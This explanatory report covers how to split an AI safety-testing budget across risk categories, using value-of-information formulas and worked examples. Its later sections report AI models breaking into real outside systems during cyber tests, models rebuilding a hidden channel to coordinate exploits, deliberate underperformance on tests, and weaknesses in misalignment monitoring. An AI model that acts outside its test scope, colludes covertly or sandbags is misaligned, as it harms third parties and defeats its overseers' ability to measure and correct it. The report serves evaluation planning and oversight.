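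The useful life of a test is hard to predict, especially for question sets. A planner who isn't sure whether a set will last for two models or 20 should prefer tasks with a wide range of difficulty, because the harder ones will still be informative after models can do the rest. Partly for this reason, Open Philanthropy asks for tests that take world-class experts days or more. Its grants for evaluation work are typically between $0.2 million and $5 million, so they can cover some of the cost of building tests that would otherwise come from the developer's budget.

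Uplift trials have large fixed costs too. Amazon's team invited over 7,000 people to find its 527 participants, and staff checked more than 2,000 registrations by hand. Later trials can reuse the recruitment network, scenarios and scoring guide, although Gupta and colleagues expect the scoring rules and marks to need adjusting as models improve. They could also reuse the results of the group without AI if the new participants are similar and search engines and other public tools haven't changed much.

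Several developers can share one trial. Hong and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together, with funding from the Frontier Model Forum and the charity Sentinel Bio. Split three ways, $1.9 million is about $630,000 per developer. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running such studies periodically to measure the risk from AI models in general, instead of before each release. However, a shared trial can't show which model helped if participants could use them all.

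## Split the budget by the losses that testing can prevent

A planner can compare a biology test with a cyber test by estimating how much expected loss each would prevent. Decision theorists call this the value of information, and it equals the expected loss from deciding now minus the expected loss from deciding after seeing the test result. It is zero when no result could change the decision.

### How health economists value a study

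The value of information is usually defined as the expected money gained by learning the answer before choosing, a definition that *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces to a 1959 work by Schlaifer. An alternative from the 1960s, which also works for people who dislike risk, defines it as the most they should pay to learn the answer.

Health economists use the idea to decide which studies to fund. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, distinguish three quantities:

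- the value of perfect information, from learning every uncertain input exactly
- the value of partial perfect information, from learning one input exactly
- the value of sample information, from one particular study of a given size

The expected net benefit of sampling is the third quantity minus the study's cost. *Value of Information*, a paper on research design, describes choosing the design and sample size that maximize it. Benefits and costs have to be in the same unit, as S and K do. Britain's NICE, which advises the health service on treatments, converts health benefits to money by valuing a year of life in full health at about £20,000 to £30,000.

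The value of perfect information is the most that any study could be worth. *Using value of information methods to determine the optimal sample size*, a paper on trials for HIV patients in East Africa, therefore treats a positive value of perfect information as a necessary condition for running a new trial. This value is quick to calculate, so a planner can use it to reject capability categories before working out how many test trials each needs.

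This approach doesn't use significance levels. *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* reports the argument that they are irrelevant to cost-effectiveness decisions, which should depend only on average net benefits. Suppose the prior probability that a model is past the danger threshold is 95%, and that a model past it succeeds in 5% of trials. After 59 trials without a success, the tester can exclude a 5% success rate at the usual 95% confidence, but the probability that the model is past the threshold is still 48%. A developer facing a loss ten times the price of safeguards would keep them on.

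### What n trials are worth

The formulas below use the same assumptions as the first worked example: trials are independent, a model below the threshold never gives a dangerous result, and safeguards are fully effective. The developer adds safeguards if testing gives a dangerous result and otherwise releases the model without them.

If πS is below K, release is the default. Testing helps only when the model is dangerous and the test detects it, and then the developer loses K instead of S. The value of n trials is

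$$V(n) = \pi(S-K)\left(1-(1-q)^n\right)$$

If πS is above K, safeguards are the default, and testing helps when a clean result lets the developer release a safe model without them. This saves K with probability 1 − π. But a dangerous model also passes with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and the developer then loses S instead of K. The value is

$$V(n) = \max\left\{0,\ K(1-\pi) - \pi(S-K)(1-q)^n\right\}$$

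The maximum is there because a developer can ignore a clean result that is too weak to justify release.

In an example with π = 0.3, S = $100 million, K = $10 million and q = 5%, safeguards are the default because release has an expected loss of $30 million.

| Trials | Expected loss prevented, $ million |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 26 | 0 |
| 27 | 0.24 |
| 28 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 3.5 |
| 60 | 5.8 |
| 106 | 6.9 |

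After 26 clean trials, the probability that the model is past the threshold is 10.1%, so release still has a slightly higher expected loss than the safeguards. After 27, the probability is 9.7%, the likelihood ratio has reached the required evidence, τ, and the decision changes to release. The 28th trial prevents more loss than any other. Later trials prevent less and less because the total loss prevented can't exceed K(1 − π), or $7 million.

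These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If safe models gave a dangerous result in 1% of trials and any such result led to safeguards, 106 trials would prevent $2.3 million in losses instead of $6.9 million. Related trials provide less evidence than independent ones. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Papamarkou and colleagues about coordinating AI agents, recommends smaller updates when evidence may be correlated. If the 106 trials were 53 pairs of near-duplicates, they would prevent $5.2 million in losses, and the first 52 trials would be worth nothing.

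### Why a little testing can be worthless

*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates a 1984 theorem by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz. Under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value. If more information is ever useful, its marginal value must therefore rise before it falls, which means the value of information isn't concave.

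Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains that when there are only a few possible actions, each is best over a range of beliefs. Information that leaves the decision-maker inside the same range does not change which action is best. In the example above, a few clean trials leave the probability of danger above 10%, so safeguards are still the best choice.

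Two exceptions to the theorem matter for dividing a budget. First, if two actions are equally good under the prior, even weak evidence can make one of them better. At π = 10% in the same example, the first trial is worth $450,000. Second, Chade and Schlee describe a signal that is very unlikely at first but reveals the truth when it appears. A dangerous result is such a signal, so even the first trial has some value when release is the default.

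Radner and Stiglitz pointed out that buyers won't buy small amounts of information and that demand can jump when the price changes. If the developer in the example has plenty of money, it should buy no trials when each costs more than about $98,600, but 52 when the price is just below that.

Whitmeyer objects that the result depends on how we measure the amount of information. If the decision-maker can choose the most useful experiment of any given size, the value is concave, even for someone who judges every option by the worst prior in a set. The proof works by mixing experiments. For example, a developer could toss a coin to decide whether to run 52 trials or none. It would run 26 on average and prevent an average of $2.6 million in losses, whereas always running 26 would prevent nothing. Running 26 trials is still useless for a single release, but the proof suggests that a developer with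 many releases and little money should test different categories thoroughly at different times, rather than testing all of them a little every time.

The same reasoning applies within one release, as the earlier division of 450 million tokens among three categories showed. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* studies how to find the best of several options with a limited number of measurements. It shows that when many options look identical, ignoring some completely is often better than measuring all of them equally. It also shows that once each option has enough measurements, each further measurement adds less value than the last, so concentrating the budget on fewer options matters most when the budget is small.

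Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld (2026), in *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes*, find a similar pattern in pilot trials that use a significance test to decide whether a treatment advances to a larger trial. A very small pilot works best when it recruits from a single group, and a very large one when its participants match the whole population. Their proof depends on the significance test, so it offers only an argument by analogy for concentrating a small evaluation budget.

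### Five categories and $300,000

Suppose a developer has $300,000 and five categories, each with safeguards that cost $10 million. All the inputs are invented.

| Category | π | S, $ million | q | Price of a trial | Default | Most a perfect test could prevent, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 100 | 5% | $1,000 | Release | 1.8 |
| B | 30% | 100 | 5% | $1,000 | Safeguards | 7.0 |
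| C | 95% | 100 | 5% | $1,000 | Safeguards | 0.5 |
| D | 0.05% | 10,000 | 0.1% | $1,000 | Release | 5.0 |
| E | 10% | 50 | 30% | $20,000 | Release | 4.0 |

The next table shows how many trials each category gets under six rules, and the total expected loss prevented under each rule. A little money may go unspent when a category's share doesn't pay for a whole number of trials.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Loss prevented, $ million |
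|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal money | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 3 | 10.4 |
| In proportion to S | 3 | 3 | 3 | 290 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Square-root rule | 18 | 18 | 18 | 186 | 3 | 4.6 |
| In proportion to πS | 4 | 66 | 208 | 11 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Best single trial each time | 58 | 0 | 0 | 82 | 8 | 5.9 |
| Best split | 54 | 106 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 12.2 |

Dividing by severity does worst because it puts 97% of the money into D, where even 290 trials would detect a dangerous model only a quarter of the time. The square-root rule spreads the money more evenly but still gives B too few trials to change the decision. Multiplying likelihood by severity, as is common in risk registers, puts most of the money into C, where the developer is already almost sure to keep the safeguards.

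Equal shares prevent 85% as much loss as the best split. This is partly luck, because they give B 60 trials, well above the 27 it needs. With a budget of $125,000, each category would get $25,000, and B's trials would prevent nothing. Equal shares would then prevent $2.6 million in losses, while the best split (16 trials in A, 69 in B and two in E) would prevent $9.3 million.

At the best split, the last trial in A prevents about $5,900 of expected loss and the last in B about $6,200, so moving a trial between them would gain nothing. E's seventh trial prevents about $7,100 for each $1,000 spent, and its eighth would prevent only $4,900 for each $1,000. Each of these trials prevents far more loss than it costs, so a larger budget would be worthwhile. If every trial cost ten times as much and the budget also grew tenfold, to $3 million, the developer should stop after spending about $2.6 million,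 because further trials would cost more than the losses they prevent.

The plan will often cost less than $300,000. If B's model is dangerous, testing for B stops at the first dangerous result, so that testing uses about 80 of its 106 trials on average. The planner can recalculate and spend the unused money elsewhere.

### Why C and D get nothing

In C, the developer would need 101 clean trials before it could justify release. The budget covers that many, but they would use a third of it, and even a perfect test would prevent only $0.5 million in losses because the model is probably dangerous. Equal shares give C 60 trials, which is too few to change the decision. The developer should add the safeguards in C and use the testing budget elsewhere.

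D comes closer to being funded, because its first trial would prevent about $5,000 in losses, only slightly less than the last trials in A and B. With a budget of $308,000, D would get its first trial. However, testing D would still prevent little loss, because its test so rarely detects a dangerous model. Spending the entire $300,000 on D would prevent only $1.3 million in losses.

If a better test for D could raise q to 5% at $10,000 per trial, the first trial would prevent $25,000 in losses for each $1,000 spent. The best split would then be 34 trials in A, 86 in B, ten in D and four in E. It would prevent $13.2 million in losses, almost $1 million more than with the existing test. If the developer will use the better test for only one release, it should pay no more than that difference to design it. Severity is a good reason to look for a better test in D, but not to buy more of the existing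 one.

### How the priors change the split

The table varies B's prior and keeps everything else the same. The last column shows what happens if the planner wrongly believes the prior is 30% and uses the original split.

| B's prior | B's default | Best number of trials in B | Prevented by the best split, $ million | Prevented by the original split, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Release | 75 | 9.92 | 9.84 |
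| 10% | Either | 88 | 14.35 | 14.32 |
| 30% | Safeguards | 106 | 12.24 | 12.24 |
| 60% | Safeguards | 113 | 9.14 | 9.12 |
| 90% | Safeguards | 127 | 6.09 | 6.01 |
| 95% | Safeguards | 0 | 5.87 | 5.49 |

Testing prevents the most loss when the prior is 10%, where release and safeguards are equally good. As the prior rises above 10%, B needs more clean trials to justify release, while the benefit of release shrinks. Eventually the trials aren't worth running, and B's share falls suddenly from 127 to zero.

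For priors from 5% to 90%, using the wrong prior costs less than $0.1 million. This is reassuring, because nobody is likely to know the prior to within a factor of two. After 106 clean trials, the developer would release at every prior in the table, so the mistake affects only how it divided the money. With 40 trials, the mistake could also affect the release decision, since 40 clean trials justify release at a prior of 30% but not at 60%.

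C's share changes just as suddenly. With B's prior back at 30%, C gets nothing until its own prior falls to about 85%, and then it gets about 100 trials at once. D's share changes more gradually. Raising its prior from 0.05% to 0.06% moves only one trial from A to D and hardly changes the total.

### A procedure for finding the split

The fifth rule in the comparison, which always buys the best single trial, is called a greedy rule. It never buys a trial in B, because the first one is worth nothing on its own, so it misses the most valuable category. A planner can avoid this by considering blocks of trials:

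1. Compare πS with K in each category to find the default decision.
2. Calculate the value of a perfect test, and drop any category where it is less than the price of the trials needed to change the decision.
3. Calculate V(n) for every number of trials the budget allows.
4. In each category, find the block of trials with the highest value per dollar. When release is the default, this is a single trial.
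5. Buy the best block, recalculate the value of further trials in that category, and repeat until the money runs out.
6. Check a few other splits, especially ones that add or remove an expensive trial.
7. Repeat the calculation with the inputs at both ends of their ranges.

In the example, B's best block is 52 trials, which prevent an average of $98,600 in losses each. That is more than the $90,000 for A's first trial and the $60,000 per $1,000 spent for E's, so the planner starts with B. Repeating this comparison leads to the best split.

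The block rule can fail when the budget is too small for the best block. With $33,000, the developer does best by running 13 trials in A and one in E, but with $34,000 it should put everything into B. The planner has to compare whole splits to notice this.

*Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids* (Udell and Boyd, 2014) studies how to divide resources among activities whose returns are S-shaped, first accelerating and then levelling off. B's curve fits the paper's definition. Udell and Boyd prove that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly, but their method works well when there are only a few limits, such as dollars, expert hours and days. *Solving knapsack problems with S-curve return functions* gives a practical algorithm for investments that come in whole numbers.

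A planner with a few categories and one money limit can find the best split exactly. Let Fⱼ(b) be the most loss that b dollars can prevent in the first j categories, with F₀ equal to zero. Then

$$F_j(b) = \max_{n}\ \left[V_j(n) + F_{j-1}(b - c_j n)\right]$$

For each category, the computer tries every affordable n and adds the best result it has already found for spending the remaining money on earlier categories. In steps of $1,000, the five-category example takes fewer than 200,000 comparisons, which a laptop can do almost instantly. If expert time is scarce, the planner can add the shadow price of that time to the price of a trial or set a second limit for expert time.

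### What if the inputs are invented?

Critics can fairly call a precise split based on guessed inputs false precision. Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge a related objection, that specifying priors may be an unnecessary burden when other methods offer worst-case guarantees. They reply that beliefs and costs are useful for deciding whether more information is worth its cost. The planner faces that same decision, but this doesn't make the guesses more accurate.

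One response is to plan for the worst prior in each category, which in the formulas above is always the highest, because only dangerous models cause losses beyond the cost of safeguards. If B's range extends to 95%, a worst-case planner keeps B's safeguards without testing for B. This is safe, but it can waste money on safeguards that a test would probably have shown unnecessary.

Minimax regret is often a better rule. A split's regret is how much less loss it prevents than the best split for the true inputs. The planner calculates each split's regret under each plausible set of inputs and chooses the split whose largest regret is smallest.

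Suppose nobody knows whether D's test detects a dangerous model in 0.1% or 1% of trials.

| Trials in A, B, C, D, E | Regret if q is 0.1%, $ million | Regret if q is 1%, $ million | Largest regret, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54, 106, 0, 0, 7 | 0 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| 32, 85, 0, 103, 4 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 40, 93, 0, 67, 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60, 60, 60, 60, 3 | 1.85 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The first two splits are each best for one value of q. The third gives D some money in case D's test is better than it seems, and it never does much worse than the best split. Equal shares also fund D, but they waste so much on C and give B so little that their largest regret is almost as high as that of ignoring D.

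Minimax regret doesn't need a probability for each value of q, but someone still has to list the plausible values. Adding an extreme value to that list can change the answer a lot. Li and colleagues observe that minimax regret designs usually look quite different from their own concentrated ones, so the planner should choose between the two approaches before seeing which categories each one favours.

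The planner can also pay to learn an uncertain input. If the two values of q are equally likely, finding out which is right before dividing the budget would be worth about $240,000. This is the value of partial perfect information that Jackson and colleagues describe. That amount can justify running D's test on a positive control first. Learning B's prior more exactly would hardly improve the split, even though its range is wide.

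### Can one enormous loss take the whole budget?

People who use expected losses often worry that a tiny chance of an enormous disaster will outweigh everything else. This happens under rules that divide the budget according to severity. But the value of testing can never exceed K(1 − π), because a developer that fears a huge loss can always pay for the safeguards.

In D, raising S from $10 billion to $19 billion increases the best number of trials from zero to 37. At $30 billion, the best number is zero again. Release then has an expected loss of $15 million, so safeguards become the default, and the developer would need 406 clean trials to justify removing them. A loss this large determines whether to use the safeguards, but it doesn't reduce the budget for the other tests.

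This is less reassuring when adequate safeguards don't exist and the only alternative is to cancel the release. K might then be hundreds of millions of dollars, and one category could reasonably take most of the budget. A planner who doesn't trust the estimate of S can cap the share any category receives and calculate how much less loss the testing would prevent.

### A duty to test everything

A developer may owe the public evidence about every severe category, even when the evidence wouldn't change its decision. Governments and other developers may use the results, and some laws and published commitments require particular tests. The formulas leave out these reasons for testing because they include only the losses that the developer's own decision can prevent.

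Health economists deal with a similar problem by multiplying the benefit per patient by the number of people the decision will affect, now and in the future. A planner could likewise include a result's value for later models or other developers. Jackson and colleagues warn that the size of the affected population is uncertain, and the number of developers who would act on a result is probably even harder to estimate.

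A simpler response is to set a minimum share for every category and divide the rest by value. Udell and Boyd's formulation allows both minimums and maximums. In the five-category example, a minimum of $20,000 per category gives 44 trials in A, 96 in B, 20 in C, 20 in D and six in E. This split prevents $12.0 million in losses, only $0.2 million less than the best split. Raising the minimum to $60,000 gives equal shares, which prevent $1.8 million less.

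A small minimum for each category therefore uses little of the budget and protects against having badly misjudged one. But twenty clean trials in C still leave an 87% chance that the model is past the threshold, so they can't support a claim that C is safe. If the public needs strong evidence about C, the minimum has to be large enough to provide it, and the developer should ask for a bigger budget instead of taking the money from B.

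## Check the allocation for the ways it fails

The calculation behind the best split assumes that each category's test can go wrong separately, that the list of categories is complete, that the inputs are current, and that nobody chose them to get a particular answer. A reviewer should check these assumptions before relying on the split.

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error | Every category is clean, and one team, tool or contractor did all the tests | A positive control and a second team with different tools |
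| Missing category | An incident or odd result fits no row | A reserve of money and expert hours |
| Stale inputs | The priors describe an older model, or almost every model passes a test | Triggers for redoing the split |
| Incentives | Late changes to the inputs all favour release | Inputs fixed in advance, with an outsider checking them |

### One error can make every category look safe

Suppose a developer tests 30 categories, each with a 10% prior probability that the model is past the danger threshold, so it expects three dangerous categories on average. One team does all the elicitation with the same tools, and every result is clean. If the team's method works, it detects a model past the threshold 90% of the time. But there is a 10% chance that the method has a fault, such as software that crashes on long tasks, and detects nothing in any category.

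A planner who treats the 30 tests as independent would use the average detection rate, 81%, and conclude that the expected number of dangerous categories has fallen from 3 to 0.6. But a working method would find nothing in all 30 categories only (1 − 0.1 × 0.9)³⁰ of the time, or 5.9%, while a faulty one would always find nothing. The probability of a fault is now

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.059} \approx 0.65$$

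The method is therefore probably faulty, and the expected number of dangerous categories is still about 2.1. The clean results are suspicious because the planner expected some danger. If every prior were 1%, 30 clean results would raise the chance of a fault only from 10% to 13%.

One check that uses little of the budget is to run the method on a positive control. If the method detects the control's ability, it can't have a fault that blocks all detection, and the expected number of dangerous categories falls to about 0.3. However, a cyber control won't reveal a mistake that affects only the biology tests, so a second team should repeat a few tests in different areas with its own tools.

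A model may also underperform on purpose. Kaur points out that if it follows a single policy whenever it detects a test, all the tests together can't provide more evidence than that policy reveals.

Shared errors have already caused harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cyber tests. One outside partner had built all the tests involved. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet.

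Anthropic's first search for such incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. The search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the omission only while gathering material for METR. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other incident as severe.

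Using Claude to review Claude's transcripts could introduce another shared error. The wider scan found all four known incidents again, which is a small positive control. But four successes in four attempts show only that the detection rate is above 47%, at 95% confidence, and the four incidents were similar.

### Threats that no category covers

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a cyber test, so OpenAI was already funding tests in that category. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes another incident in a category that was already being tested. In an AISI cyber test, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, including an attack on a real software project.

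A cyber row like the one in the earlier table wouldn't have covered either incident. That row is for deciding whether to limit some functions to vetted customers, and such a limit wouldn't stop a model from attacking outsiders during a test. A planner can add a row for this threat now, but the next unexpected incident may involve a different one.

There were warnings before the OpenAI incident. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, OpenAI's models had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits weeks earlier, after receiving training tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI fixed the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training. Within days, the models rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used during the break-ins.

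Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents involving Claude to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in earlier system cards. Testers may therefore notice a threat long before it gets a row and a budget. If the planner holds some money back from the listed categories as a reserve, testers can investigate the threat immediately.

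### How large a reserve to keep

In the five-category example, the best split of $300,000 among the listed categories prevents $12.24 million in expected losses. The table shows how much this amount falls if the planner keeps some of the money in reserve for an unlisted threat. It assumes that testing such a threat would use the whole reserve and prevent $2 million in losses on average.

| Reserve | Prevented in listed categories, $ million | Given up, $ million | Chance of an unlisted threat that justifies the reserve |
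|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.24 | 0 | – |
| $30,000 (10%) | 12.03 | 0.21 | 10% or more |
| $60,000 (20%) | 11.74 | 0.50 | 25% or more |
| $150,000 (50%) | 10.04 | 2.20 | Never |

Reserving the first $30,000 gives up little because the money comes from the least valuable trials. A reserve of half the budget would have to prevent more than $2.2 million in losses to be worthwhile, even if an unlisted threat were certain to appear.

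A developer can estimate that chance from its own record. If two of its last ten releases needed an unplanned test, the estimate is 20%, which justifies the 10% reserve but not the 20% one. Ten releases are too few for a precise estimate, since the 95% Wilson interval runs from 6% to 51%. In this example, a reserve of anywhere from zero to 20% of the budget is defensible, and 10% is a sensible starting point. A planner could justify a larger reserve for a model much more capable than the last one.

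Less of the reserve goes unused if the planner sets a date for releasing leftover money early enough to spend it on automated tests. The reserve also needs some expert hours.

Early stopping isn't a reliable substitute for a reserve. In category B, it saves about $86,000 on average if the model is dangerous, but nothing if the model is safe.

### Count containment as part of the price

The price of a trial should include the cost of keeping the model contained and dealing with any damage. If each trial has a probability x of causing an incident that costs D, the full price is

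$$c_{\text{full}} = c + xD + \text{isolation cost per trial}$$

The simulated network attack described earlier costs $20,000 per attempt. If unauthorised actions occur as often as in AISI's test (9 of 43 attempts), and each incident costs an invented $50,000 to investigate and repair, the average full cost is about $30,500 per attempt. The $400,000 budget then buys 13 attempts instead of 20. The likelihood ratio after a clean test rises from 0.012 to 0.055, which no longer meets the strictest τ in that row, 0.014.

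If an isolated environment prevented all these incidents, it would save about $10,500 per attempt. An environment that cost $100,000 would pay for itself after ten attempts. Several categories could share the environment, so the planner should count its cost once.

Isolation can also make a test less sensitive. Irregular cut off internet access in its tests of GPT-6 Astra and got less alarming results than OpenAI did, though other differences may explain this. A tester who isolates a model should therefore measure q again under the new conditions. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access for the Mythos 5 test, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time, but has since changed this practice.

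### Inputs that go out of date

A planner who sets priors only when a model is released may overlook a more capable one that staff already use. In August, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had built two successors to Mythos 5 and that its staff heavily used the stronger one. The planner should also review the priors before staff start using a new model. In a June progress report, METR (2026) says periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising for judging misalignment risk than assessments of one model at its public release.

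Developers waste money if they keep running saturated tests out of habit. In the five-category example, moving $10,000 from a saturated test to categories A and B would prevent about $50,000 more in expected losses.

Replacing a saturated test with weak evidence isn't much better. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, most of Anthropic's tests of model autonomy were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Even if all 16 had said no, as many as 17% of similar staff might have said yes (95% upper bound). In its May summary of the review, METR (2026) also criticises the survey's wording and coarse answer options, and says that Anthropic counted one missing answer as a no.

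A planner may also stop checking a category because safeguards are already in place. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that detects dangerous requests. The gap affected the company's assessment of known chemical and biological weapons.

Category C shows how large the loss from such a gap can be. Its prior is 95% and its S is $100 million, so the developer keeps the safeguards on and buys no capability tests. If the safeguards let through a tenth of the harm, the remaining expected loss is $9.5 million, which is 19 times what a perfect capability test could prevent. Treating a threshold as crossed is a good reason to stop testing the capability, but the planner should move some of the money to testing the safeguards.

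CSIS recommends reassessing a model after material changes in its performance. The planner needs more specific triggers:

| Trigger | What to recalculate |
|---|---|
| Partial scores rise faster than the forecast range | π in that category and any linked to it |
| Better tools or a larger token budget reveal new abilities | q and π |
| Older models known to be below the threshold pass the test | q and the false-alarm rate; stop buying the test if it no longer separates models |
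| The developer changes a threshold | All the inputs in that row |
| The developer adds users, releases the weights or gives staff a new model | S |
| A safeguard fails or becomes much cheaper | S, K and the default decision |
| A test affects real systems | The price of a trial, and the list of categories |
| Three months pass without any other trigger | All rows, briefly |

Small changes in a prior rarely justify a new split, except near the values where a category's share of the budget jumps, as it does for B and C in the example. The planner can find these values in advance and redo the split when an estimate gets close to one of them.

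### When a developer judges its own evidence

Developers choose the categories, set the priors and decide when to stop testing, and they lose money when a release is late. Even an honest developer may look harder for mistakes in a worrying result than in a reassuring one. Leaving out a category is especially tempting because it requires no false numbers. In the example, dropping D would remove $5 million in expected losses from the table.

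METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest how much an outside reviewer can add. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

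METR's judgement therefore depends more on a low prior than on strong test results. That prior will become less reassuring as models become more capable. For the next model, Anthropic would probably gain more from measuring how often its methods detect known misalignment than from running them more often.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment, and that it could probably limit the harm from narrower kinds. The report acknowledges that hidden capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes and that its models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. It also raised the company's risk rating from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE says Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic and METR recognise some of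 the same weaknesses but disagree about how much confidence the evidence supports.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but redacted nothing.

METR had reached a similar verdict on the earlier report's claim that the risk from automated research was very low. It agreed with the claim but found the report's evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. Evidence that appeared after the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests, changed its view.

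The August report's claims about automated research show why access to unpublished evidence matters. The public version said that AI had not yet doubled Anthropic's pace of progress. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put its central estimate of the speedup just below twofold and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

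Even then, the public could see only part of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement.

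Kaur recommends that developers register their categories, target rates, sampling plans and decision rules before testing. Independent bodies would keep private sets of test prompts and check whether each test was strong enough to support the developer's claim. A developer could also let an outside reviewer choose how to spend part of the reserve. The reviewer could test a category that the developer had left out or given a conveniently low prior.

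### What an allocation report should disclose

Kaur proposes a 22-field template for each category in which a test finds nothing harmful. Kaur says that a laboratory already has the necessary data when it runs the test. This is optimistic, because measuring q and the false-alarm rate requires extra runs on other models. A report on the whole allocation should combine Kaur's most useful fields with the reasons for the split:

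- the decision, π, S, K and q for each category, with their ranges, who set them and any later changes
- the money, computation and expert hours spent on each category, on containment and from the reserve
- every category with no testing, or too little to change the decision, and the reason
- the method used, what counted as one trial, how many trials there were and how many gave dangerous results
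- the number of answers per prompt and how strongly related results were correlated
- the stopping rule, and whether the tester followed it
- the upper bound on the rate, the required evidence τ, and the likelihood ratio of the result
- the positive control used to measure q, and the false-alarm rate or an upper limit on it

The table shows part of such a report for the five-category example, assuming that every test came out clean.

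| Category | Spent | Likelihood ratio | Chance the model is past the threshold, before and after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $54,000 | 0.063 | 2%, 0.13% | Release without extra safeguards |
| B | $106,000 | 0.004 | 30%, 0.19% | Release without extra safeguards |
| C | $0 | 1 | 95%, 95% | Keep safeguards; a test would prevent little loss |
| D | $0 | 1 | 0.05%, 0.05% | Release without extra safeguards; the existing test is too weak |
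| E | $140,000 | 0.082 | 10%, 0.9% | Release without extra safeguards |

A summary of "no dangerous results in any category" would be true, but readers couldn't tell from it that nobody tested C or D. D still has an expected loss of $5 million, more than A, B and E combined after their clean tests. If a danger is so rare that no feasible number of clean trials could provide the required evidence, Kaur wants the developer to say so and name the other evidence it relies on.

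Some of these details could help attackers or competitors. CSIS suggests publishing enough for an audit without giving instructions for misuse or exposing trade secrets. A developer that has to withhold evidence can list the important evidence it can and can't discuss, as METR did. An outside reviewer should still see the full version, including the reasons for spending nothing on a category.
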